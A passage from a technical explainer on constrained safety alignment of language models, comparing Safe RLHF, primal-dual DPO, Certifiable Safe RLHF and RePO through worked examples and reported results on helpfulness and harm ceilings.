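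Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. They maximised a helpfulness score while requiring a minimum level of safety, with β = 0.1. To calculate the weights, they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and safety. They then trained eight models with different weights and measured how much safer each was than the original model on the dataset's test prompts.

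| Weight (λ) | Predicted improvement | 95% interval for the measured improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Five predictions fall inside the interval and one lies on its upper edge. The other two are slightly too low, so those models were safer than predicted. This is good agreement for weights calculated before any training. The table also shows that it is hard to tell from a weight what level it will produce. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 1.62 points to the predicted improvement, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds only 0.85.

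The same score models guided the training and measured the result, so the table is evidence that the calculation works, but not that the answers are safe. As a separate check, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. At any given level of helpfulness, the version with score models was the safest of the methods they compared, which included Safe RLHF. The version without score models did slightly worse, probably because response probabilities were a less reliable guide to human judgements than the score models.

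Each model took about 15 hours to train on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. An earlier constrained method took 20 hours per run on a more powerful card, and Huang and colleagues put the saving at 25% or more. The comparison is rough, since the teams used different hardware and data, and the Safe RLHF paper doesn't report a running time. All the experiments had just one floor.

A theorem limits how far errors in the learned scores can cause the trained model to fall short of the true floor. The shortfall is at most proportional to ε, the typical error in score differences. The factor multiplying ε grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference model, so the guarantee is weakest for the most demanding floors. The theorem assumes that the truly best policy meets the floor when judged by the learned scores. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* argues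 that this assumption is hard to verify.

### Other uses of the formula

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* uses the formula to train for one quality at a time. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

exp((r + λa)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(λa/β)

A developer can train for readability first, then use the result as the reference model when training for accuracy. In the example, the first step gives shares of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Multiplying them by exp(0.622a/2) and rescaling gives 0.514, 0.177 and 0.309, the same shares as training for both qualities at once. The developer can therefore use separate datasets, or start from a model that someone else has already trained for readability. But the developer still has to find a value for the multiplier λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticises the stepwise method for assuming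 that the developer knows the right value, and for an error bound that can grow without limit when the guess is bad.

That paper's own method doesn't need the multiplier in advance. It also uses less memory than Huang and colleagues' method, training two models instead of three, because it gets the reward from a model already trained on reward preferences. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* relies on the same convexity when it applies its thresholds during generation.

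### Models with limited parameters

Training can't set the probability of each response separately in a real language model, because the model's parameters determine all the probabilities together. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* acknowledges that the optimization problem can then be non-convex.

A gap can arise, for example, in a model with one parameter, θ, that writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^−θ. The model writes almost only A when θ is large, almost only C when θ is very negative, and each a third of the time when θ = 0. It can't alternate between A and C without also writing B. With a floor of 5 on average accuracy, its best setting is θ ≈ 0.26, which gives a readability of 7.18.

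When β is 0.2, this setting has an objective value of 7.17. The lowest bound that any weight gives is 7.53, so the gap is 0.36. The weighted sum is highest at the extremes, as it was for three separate behaviours, and no weight leads to θ ≈ 0.26. When β is 2, the gap disappears because the stronger penalty keeps the model close to the reference and away from the extremes. The single parameter then only reduces the value of the best policy, from 7.27 to 7.14.

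Large networks are far more flexible than this, and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds what their limits can do. Its bound on the duality gap is

(M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν

where M limits the size of the scores, ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers, and ν measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. With M = 10, β = 2, a multiplier of 0.62 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.18. The bound grows with the multipliers, so floors that demand a large sacrifice leave more room for error. This is a more specific version of the earlier result that the gap in constrained reinforcement learning is proportional to the approximation error.

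A small gap doesn't guarantee that the trained policy comes equally close to meeting its floor. The paper's bounds on how much reward the policy loses and how far it violates the floors are of order √ν, where ν is the network's error, so making ν 100 times smaller tightens the bounds only tenfold. Nobody has a practical way to measure ν for a large language model, so the bounds are more useful for reassurance than for planning.

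The paper also changes the method, because the one-shot calculation assumes that training will produce π_λ exactly, and a network with limited parameters may miss it. The developer can instead train the model under the current weight, measure the accuracy it reaches, adjust the weight and train again, though this gives up part of the one-shot method's saving. In the paper's experiments, which include a test with two floors, the one-shot method tended to fall short of low floors and overshoot high ones. Huang and colleagues' eight models show the opposite pattern, if anything, with measured improvements mostly above the prediction at low weights and slightly below it at high ones. A developer therefore can't correct the one-shot weight by a standard amount and has to measure the trained model.

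### A few fixed models or drafts

The smooth relation between weight and level also fails when the choice is between a few finished models. Suppose a provider must release one of three models, which always write A, B and C respectively. With the uniform reference and β = 2, the KL penalty lowers all three scores by 2.20 points, so it doesn't change their ranking. Again, no weight makes B the best choice, and the gap is 1.75.

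The provider can get around this by using more than one model. For example, the models for λ = 0.4 and λ = 1 have average accuracies of 3.82 and 7.45. Only the second meets a floor of 5, and its readability is 5.67. If the provider sends a random third of the requests to the second model and the rest to the first, average accuracy is about 5 and average readability is about 7.48. After the KL penalty, the objective is 7.26, almost as high as the 7.27 of a model trained with exactly the right weight. Two models may be enough to meet any average floor between their own average accuracies, though the user can't tell which model wrote her summary.

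A similar problem arises when a model writes several drafts and picks one. If the drafts are A, B and C, picking the draft with the highest weighted sum never selects B. The model could instead pick at random with probabilities proportional to exp((r + λa)/β), but this reproduces π_λ only when there are many drafts. With two drafts from the uniform reference and λ = 0.622, average accuracy is 5.43 and average readability is 6.99, instead of 5.00 and 7.44. The result stays closer to the reference model because the model can choose only from the drafts it has.

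The same effect appears in Huang and colleagues' first stage. With fewer than about 100 sampled responses per prompt, the calculated weight was too high, especially for large margins. Reweighting a small sample can't move the average far from the reference model's, so a large improvement seems to require a larger weight than it does. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

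### A weight reused on new prompts

A weight calculated on one set of prompts matches the floor only for similar prompts. Suppose the user moves to a field where papers are harder to summarise, and every behaviour loses 2 points of accuracy. A now has an accuracy of 0, B has 3 and C has 8. With the old weight of 0.622, the probabilities stay the same because the equal losses cancel out, so average accuracy falls from 5 to 3. The margin over the reference model is still −0.67, so a developer who checked only the margin would miss the drop.

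If the accuracies fall by different amounts, the margin can fail too. If they are 1, 3 and 6, the old weight gives an average accuracy of 2.1, which is 1.2 below the reference model's 3.3. Meeting the floor of 5 on these papers would take a weight of about 1.9, three times the old one.

Huang and colleagues calculated the weights on a sample of 1,000 prompts and measured the trained models on the dataset's test prompts. The good agreement is some evidence that a weight can be reused on similar requests, but because all the prompts came from the same dataset, it is little evidence for reuse on a new subject or with a new group of users. The developer can check a weight on new prompts with fairly little computation by drawing responses from the reference model, scoring them and recalculating the weight, without any training. If the weight has changed much, the model needs retraining, and until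 then a user who was promised an accuracy of 5 may be getting 3.

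## Training a model under a floor: Safe RLHF and its successors

A developer who doesn't want to calculate the weight in advance can let training adjust it until the model meets the floor. The best-known example for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training with a reward model. *Safe RLHF* trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness below a ceiling. Helpfulness corresponds to readability in the medical summaries example, and the ceiling on harm corresponds to the user's accuracy floor.

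### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one overall. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. To pick one, the annotator has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the developer never learns how much weight each received.

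Dai and colleagues had annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.

Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of the safety judgements, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Agreement was modest in every case, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time, but asking separate questions did help. When Dai and colleagues spot-checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones they sampled and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. They also found that crowdworkers could struggle with these "artificially decoupled" qualities, and wrote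 guides to explain the difference.

The researchers also trained a model conventionally, on combined preferences over the same first-round answers. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The comparison changes two things at once, because the conventional model had neither separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness nor a ceiling on harm.

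### Where the zero comes from

The reward model for helpfulness needs only the rankings. Rankings determine scores only up to an arbitrary constant, which matters when a quality has a floor or a ceiling but not when the model only maximises it.

Suppose doctors compare the three summaries and find C more accurate than B and B more accurate than A. Scores of 2, 5 and 10 for A, B and C fit these comparisons exactly as well as scores of −3, 0 and 5, but a floor of 5 admits both B and C under the first set and only C under the second. Now suppose the doctors also mark A as unacceptable and B and C as acceptable, and the developer wants acceptable summaries to score above zero. The first set of scores must then shift down by between 2 and 5 points to put A below zero and B above it. A doctor could now check whether a summary that meets a floor of zero is in fact acceptable.

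Dai and colleagues do this for harm with a *cost model*, a second scorer whose output c should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. For each pair, let y⁺ be the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and y⁻ the other one. Let s be +1 for an answer with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label. The cost model minimises the average of

−log σ(c(y⁺) − c(y⁻)) − log σ(s⁺c(y⁺)) − log σ(s⁻c(y⁻))

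The first term is the usual comparison. The other two penalise an answer whose score has the wrong sign. If an unsafe answer scores 2 and a safe one scores −1, the loss is about 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but gives the safe answer a score of 2, which has the wrong sign, so the loss rises to about 2.18.

Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms by imagining a borderline answer with a cost of exactly zero. They read an unsafe label as a judgement that the answer is more harmful than this borderline one, which makes labels comparisons too, all against the same reference point. No one has to write the borderline answer, because only its score enters the formula. In effect, the annotation guide sets the level, and with a looser list of harms, a cost of zero would allow more harm.

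Safe RLHF also tested labels alone, using the output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. According to the paper, the rankings give training a direction in which to improve, while the labels show when the model has improved enough.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings can also shift the scores so that zero no longer separates safe answers from unsafe ones. K answers to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K safety labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. In their toy example, one safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and another answer, also labelled safe, is slightly more harmful. With two comparisons per label, the best-fitting score for the second answer is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

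The example doesn't match the loss above, which counts the labels again in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the second answer's best score is −0.45, which is on the correct side.

Their measurements are harder to dismiss. In their test on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported between 84% and 96% for their cost models. A misplaced cut-off would produce this pattern, since a model can rank answers sensibly and still score almost all of them above zero. Whichever figure is right, if the zero point is off by a few points, a ceiling on the score will be far stricter or laxer than the developer intended, and nothing in training will reveal the error.

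### Training under the ceiling

Dai and colleagues then trained the language model with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model's response probabilities. The model answers a batch of prompts, the two scorers rate the answers, and PPO updates the model to increase r − λc, where the multiplier λ is now a weight on harm. The adaptive rule raises or lowers λ according to a running average of the cost. The rule is applied to the logarithm of λ, so λ never reaches zero. The ceiling applies to the average cost, although Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a condition on every answer.

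The researchers ran the whole procedure three times. The ceiling on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. By the cost model's formula, an answer with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being more harmful than the borderline answer. The second and third rounds began with red-teaming, in which researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Annotators then labelled new answers, and the researchers trained new scorers.

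Training with a ceiling on harm still required hand-set numbers. The multiplier started at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, and its step size rose from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round. Training also included two goals that had no required level and so needed weights. The KL penalty had a strength of 0.1, and the weight on a term that rewarded the model for still reproducing its original instruction data fell from 8 to 2 to 1.

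### Results over three rounds

Safe RLHF started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Annotators judged 53.08% of that model's answers to the evaluation prompts to be harmful. After three rounds of training, the final model, Beaver-v3, gave harmful answers 2.45% of the time.

Helpfulness also improved. In side-by-side comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 gained about 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that a judge would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave broadly similar results. Both qualities could improve because Alpaca-7B was far from the best achievable trade-off between them. A model that already does well on both might still lose helpfulness under a ceiling on harm.

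The full procedure, including its new labels, scorers and attack prompts, produced the fall from 53.08% to 2.45%, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the adaptive multiplier alone. The result also depends on the test prompts. When Pandit and colleagues gave a Safe RLHF model the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public collection of requests meant to get round safety training, human evaluators judged 86 of the answers unsafe.

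A 2023 experiment on Alpaca-7B also provides limited evidence about current models, which have usually had extensive safety training and have fewer harmful answers left to remove. Some newer tests use even smaller models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of ceiling, with scorers from the Safe RLHF project, to Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters. The test checks that an algorithm runs on language data, but it can't show whether the method scales up.

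### The seven fixed weights

To test what the adaptive multiplier added, Dai and colleagues also trained models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues judged the improvements inferior to Safe RLHF's.

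Once an adaptive multiplier settles, it is a weight. If λ settles at 1.4, for example, the model trains on r − 1.4c from then on, and a developer could have chosen 1.4 at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that training with the ceiling produced a behaviour that no weight could produce.

A coarse list of weights can make the adaptive method look better even when every floor has a matching weight. Take the three summaries with a KL penalty of β = 2, where the duality gap is zero and a weight of 0.622 meets an average accuracy floor of 5. The seven weights in the experiment would give these results:

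| Weight on accuracy | Mean readability | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.28 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 7.97 | 4.30 |
| 0.622 (found by the multiplier) | 7.44 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.67 | 7.45 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 9.86 |
| 5, 10 or 100 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

Only the weights of 1 and above, out of the seven, meet the floor, and the most readable of those models scores 5.67, compared with 7.44 for the multiplier. A weight between 0.5 and 1 would have closed the gap. The real list may also have skipped a useful weight in that range, since Huang and colleagues' models, which also started from Alpaca, changed a great deal between 0.5 and 1.

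If Safe RLHF clearly beat the models with weights 1 and 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the win would have to come from some difference between the runs other than the coarseness of the weights or a duality gap. In the table, no row is better than another on both qualities, and adding more weights wouldn't change that. With a duality gap, no weight selects an unsupported point such as B, but such a point is never better on both qualities than one that a weight does select.

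One candidate is the KL penalty. Safe RLHF gives half of it to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the total by 1 + λ. Multiplying back, the model in effect maximises

r − λc − (β/2)(1 + λ) KL

so the charge for moving away from the reference model grows with λ. With β = 0.1, it is 0.075 at λ = 0.5, 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 10. Dai and colleagues write the fixed-weight reward without this adjustment. If they kept the usual penalty for those runs, the charge stayed at 0.1 for every weight, and the two methods were solving different problems except at a weight of 1.

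The training path may also affect the result. An adaptive multiplier lets later updates favour helpfulness once costs are below the limit, while a large fixed weight keeps pushing costs down throughout training. With a neural network and only a few passes over the data, the two methods can produce different policies even if the multiplier ends at the same value as the fixed weight.

GPT-4's win rates also measure something other than the two scores used in training. In later tests with GPT-4 as the judge, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* found no visible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, since models rated more harmless tended to be rated more helpful too. The paper suggests this is because the test questions are all sensitive and GPT-4 tends to count a safer answer as a more helpful one. The win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore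 partly measure the same thing.

A better test would be to fix the weight at the value where the multiplier settled, keep the KL penalty the same and train again from the start. If the new model matched Safe RLHF, the advantage would come from finding the right weight. If it did worse, then changing the weight during training would itself have helped. The existing experiment supports a more practical claim, that one adaptive run can do better than seven runs with guessed, round-number weights. This is useful to developers who can do only a few runs, and it agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' small experiments on tuning.

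### Training on pairs of answers

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because the developer has to train a reward model and a cost model and then run reinforcement learning. Several successors use DPO instead. But DPO needs pairs of answers ranked by the combined score r − λc, and annotators ranked them separately for helpfulness and harm.

Constrained DPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses trained reward and cost models to re-rank the pairs by r − λc. Stepwise alignment, from the same year, doesn't use those two models but needs the right multiplier λ in advance. SafeDPO (2025) trains only one model. It swaps the two answers in a pair when annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then runs DPO on the resulting pairs.

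*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, by Du, Kong and Srikant, keeps the two-model economy and adds an update for the multiplier. The developer first trains a helpful model, π_r, with ordinary DPO. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward and the cost can both be expressed through response probabilities. Substituting these into the formula for harm comparisons gives the probability that an annotator finds y⁺ more harmful than y⁻:

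σ( (β/λ) [ log(π_r(y⁺)/π(y⁺)) − log(π_r(y⁻)/π(y⁻)) ] )

The second stage adjusts π to make the annotators' harm rankings as probable as possible, which makes harmful answers less likely than under the helpful model. The shift in log-odds is proportional to λ/β. In the summaries example, C is 5 points more accurate than B, so a multiplier of λ = 0.622 with β = 2 raises the odds of C against B by a factor of exp(0.622 × 5/2), or about 4.7.

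Written this way, the second stage is ordinary DPO on the harm rankings, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the penalty strength. Stepwise alignment uses the same objective in its second step. What primal-dual DPO adds is a way to find λ:

1. Train π with the current multiplier.
2. Sample answers from π and ask several annotators whether each one is safe.
3. If a share p of the annotators call an answer unsafe, estimate its cost as log(p/(1 − p)).
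4. Average the costs, raise λ if the average is above the ceiling, lower it if there is slack, and repeat.

Step 3 again uses safe/unsafe labels to set the zero point of the cost scale. An answer that half the annotators consider unsafe has a cost of zero, and one that three in ten consider unsafe has a cost of about −0.85.

The method's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training. After K rounds, that policy's loss of reward and its violation of the ceiling are both at most of order 1/√K, plus errors from estimating the costs and from learning the scores on limited data. The proof needs at least one policy strictly below the ceiling and a known upper limit for the multiplier. The data must also cover the answers that the trained policies tend to write, although a variant that collects new rankings during training drops this condition. Even so, the part of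 the bound that comes from learning the scores grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–answer pairs. That number is so large for a language model that a developer can't use the guarantee to decide how many rankings to collect.

In most of their experiments, Du, Kong and Srikant fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of updating it, because collecting human judgements during training is expensive. They trained these models from the Alpaca reproduction. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the models had the best reward and cost scores of the methods compared. On the Safe RLHF test set, they did worse than Beaver-v3 and about as well as the better version of stepwise alignment. They fitted on one graphics processor, whereas Beaver-v3 needed eight. SafeDPO did worse, though the researchers left out the extra supervised training that its developers recommend.

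There was one adaptive version. It started from the model with λ = 2, used an existing cost model in place of annotators, and ran for only 20 steps, less than an hour. The researchers report that it improved on its starting point considerably. Their results for four ceilings are puzzling, however:

| Ceiling on average cost | Measured cost | Measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
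| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, a looser ceiling gives a more helpful and more harmful model. But raising the ceiling by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raises the measured cost by about 1.5 points and helpfulness by almost 6. The measured levels needn't match the ceilings, because the researchers used different cost models for training and testing. Still, such a large jump from such a small change looks more like the noise of a short run than an effect of the ceiling. Another of the paper's tables, with the same test set and scorers, gives the model with the multiplier λ fixed at 3 a cost of −10.60 and a helpfulness of 0.14, better on both measures than the first three rows. This result is hard to reconcile with the reported benefit of adapting λ.

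Other successors change only the ceiling. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the condition on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, not only its mean.

### A fixed charge for the violation

Pandit and colleagues drop the adaptive multiplier. They object that its usual guarantees hold only on average over the rounds of training, and that nobody can average a large model's parameters to get the corresponding policy. This is true of the plain method, though optimistic updates like those in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* aim to make the last policy reliable. Pandit and colleagues also consider the multiplier unstable and laborious to tune. They claim that a developer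 has to tune it for individual prompts, but a ceiling on the average cost needs only one multiplier for all prompts.

Their alternative, Certifiable Safe RLHF, is to

maximise average r − λ max(0, average cost − d)

where d is the ceiling and λ stays fixed. This is the elastic floor again, with the charge on the violation and not on the cost itself, so it differs from the seven fixed weights. In training, the charge depends on the average over a batch of answers. If the batch is above the ceiling, the update pushes costs down with the full weight λ, and otherwise it ignores them.

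A charge of this kind still acts as a multiplier, whose size depends on how often the charge is active during the updates. In the example with the KL penalty, any charge above 0.622 per point of shortfall leads to the same policy, with an average accuracy of exactly 5. If the charge is 20, it needs to be active in only about 3% of updates near that policy, because 0.622 is about 3% of 20. In theory, then, the developer only needs to choose a large enough charge.

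Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, a penalty weight λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost at most ε above the ceiling, with at least as much average reward as the best policy that meets the ceiling. Their proof assumes that the best policy's average reward is not negative. Without that assumption, the required λ doubles. The guarantee is weak at the value they used, λ = 20. With rewards of up to 10, it allows the average cost to exceed the ceiling by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the excess to 0.01 would require a λ of 1,000. They acknowledge that they chose a moderate λ by experiment.

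With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. With λ = 30, every answer was in the safe region, but many had become much less helpful. A penalty on violations alone should stop acting once the average cost is below the ceiling, so this looks like overshooting, either from very large updates or from a penalty that never switched off. The second explanation is possible because the published settings list the ceiling as −0.4 and −0.5. The cost is never negative, so if those values are literal, every batch would be in violation and the method would amount to a fixed weight of 20 on the cost. The minus sign may only be a convention, because elsewhere Pandit and colleagues treat costs below 0.5 as safe.

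They also changed the cost model, training it only on safe/unsafe labels for 2,500 examples, which include harmless answers with alarming words in them. They report that the original cost model often reacts to such words. For instance, it rated a refusal to explain social engineering as unsafe because the refusal contained "dangerous" and "unethical". Dai and colleagues had found that labels alone worked worse than labels with rankings, so the choice of examples may matter as much as the form of the loss.

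To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy for each combination and had people judge the answers to the 200 JailbreakBench prompts:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed charge on violation | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Labels only | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Labels only | Fixed charge on violation | 91.5% | 85.5% |

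Switching to the fixed charge added 10.5 points of safety with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. Switching to the new cost model added 14 points without the fixed charge and 24 with it. Improving the cost model therefore helped somewhat more than changing how the ceiling was enforced, and doing both helped most. With 200 prompts, the smallest of these differences is only about twice its standard error.

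The comparison doesn't include each policy's average cost, which is what the ceiling limits. If the policies trained with an adaptive multiplier exceeded their ceiling, the fixed penalty enforced it better. If they stayed within it, the fixed penalty was only stricter, and the developer could have made the adaptive policies safer by lowering the ceiling.

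## A floor on the average and a floor on every response

A user who asks for an accuracy of at least 5 probably means that every summary she reads should reach 5. Training under an average floor doesn't guarantee this. In the example with a KL penalty of β = 2, a weight of 0.622 brings average accuracy to exactly 5, yet 51% of the summaries are type A, with an accuracy of 2. The type C summaries, which score 10, pull the average up. The share below the floor can be even larger. If fifty summaries have an accuracy of 4.9 and one has an accuracy of 10, the average is exactly 5, but 98% of the summaries are below 5.

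A *per-response floor* applies to everything the model might write:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to a(y) ≥ b for every response y with π(y) > 0

The best policy has the same form as before, except that responses below the floor get a probability of zero. A floor of 5 rules out A. B and C get probabilities proportional to exp(6/2) and exp(4/2), which normalize to 0.731 and 0.269. Mean readability is 5.46, compared with 7.44 under the average floor, and mean accuracy is 6.34.

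No choice of weight on accuracy produces this policy. With a weight of λ, the odds of B against C are exp((2 − 5λ)/2), which match the ratio of 0.731 to 0.269 only when λ is zero. At that weight, 84% of the summaries are type A. A higher weight makes A rarer but also lowers the odds of B against C. At λ = 2, the shares are 0.7% for A, 1.8% for B and 97.6% for C. B's share never exceeds 18%. No finite weight removes A completely either, because under the formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, every response that the reference model can give keeps some probability at any finite multiplier.

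What does work is a charge M on the event "accuracy below 5":

maximise E[r] − M × P(a < 5) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The charge affects only A, so the ratio of B to C doesn't change. A's share falls from 84% without a charge to 31% at M = 5, 3.5% at M = 10 and 0.02% at M = 20. As M grows, the policy approaches the one that the per-response floor gives. With the KL penalty, a finite charge makes A rare but doesn't rule it out, whereas a charge of just over 4/3 per point of shortfall was enough to rule out A in the earlier case, where the model had to pick one behaviour.

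### The substitution in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF started from a per-response ceiling. Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as

maximise E[r] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

where c is the learned cost. They then replaced this condition because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all possible responses to a prompt. The version they trained with is

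maximise E[r] subject to E[c] + d ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues introduced the number d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. Suppose no response has a cost below −20 and d is 3, which means the average cost may be at most −3. If 16% of the responses had a cost of −20, the other 84% could all be slightly above zero, on the harmful side. Dai and colleagues measured a low rate of harmful answers in the trained model, but their constraint doesn't guarantee it.

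The user could approximate a per-response floor by raising the average floor until type A summaries became rare, but this would lower readability more than a per-response floor does. Reducing A's share to 0.7% requires an average accuracy of 9.86, and readability falls to 4.08. The per-response floor removes A entirely and leaves readability at 5.46.

### Rectified policy optimisation

Peng, Guo and colleagues call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their smallest example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a ceiling of zero, although its second answer is unsafe. They also trained a real model whose average cost was already below the ceiling, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further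 training under the average ceiling made it no safer, because it already met that ceiling.

Their method, RePO, goes back to the condition c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response. It enforces the condition through

maximise E[r − λ max(0, c)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one, because any cost below zero counts as zero. Each round of training has four steps:

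1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Answers with a cost of zero or less train the model for helpfulness alone.
3. Answers with a positive cost train it on (r − λc)/(1 + λ).
4. The penalty λ goes up in proportion to the batch's average of max(0, c), until it reaches a cap.

The penalty never decreases, so it isn't an adaptive multiplier in the earlier sense. Peng and colleagues explain that the usual theorem about multipliers may fail here because it needs a policy that does strictly better than the constraint requires. No policy can, since the average of max(0, c) can't be negative. In the summaries example, removing A would take an infinite penalty, so if λ is capped, some unsafe answers should remain.

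Pandit and colleagues also penalize only violations, but they apply the penalty to the average, as max(0, average cost − d). For the policy with an average accuracy of exactly 5, their penalty would be zero. A RePO-style penalty would apply to an average shortfall of 1.54 points, since 51% of the summaries fall short by 3. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because, they argue, a constraint on every sample would focus training on the single worst violation, which they consider brittle. That objection applies less to RePO, which averages the violations instead of taking the largest.

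Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with stepwise alignment:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
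| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Stepwise | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF on Llama is a clear case of compensation. The average cost is almost 7 points below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of the answers as unsafe. How much of RePO's advantage comes from the per-response penalty is less clear. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, and Safe RLHF might have come closer with a stricter ceiling. On Alpaca, the two averages are similar, but 3.9% of RePO's answers are unsafe compared with 9.4% of Safe RLHF's, so the costs must be distributed differently. However, the Alpaca comparison used the published Safe RLHF model, whose training also differed in other ways.

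In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) return to the original safety objective as well. They rewrite this hard-constrained objective as an equivalent unconstrained one and derive SafeDPO's rule for swapping the answers in a pair from it. They also add a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. According to *BSO* (2026), this margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

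### What a confidence guarantee covers

A developer who keeps the average ceiling may at least want to be sure that the model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose a method for this, HC-RLHF, with the requirement

Pr( E[c] ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

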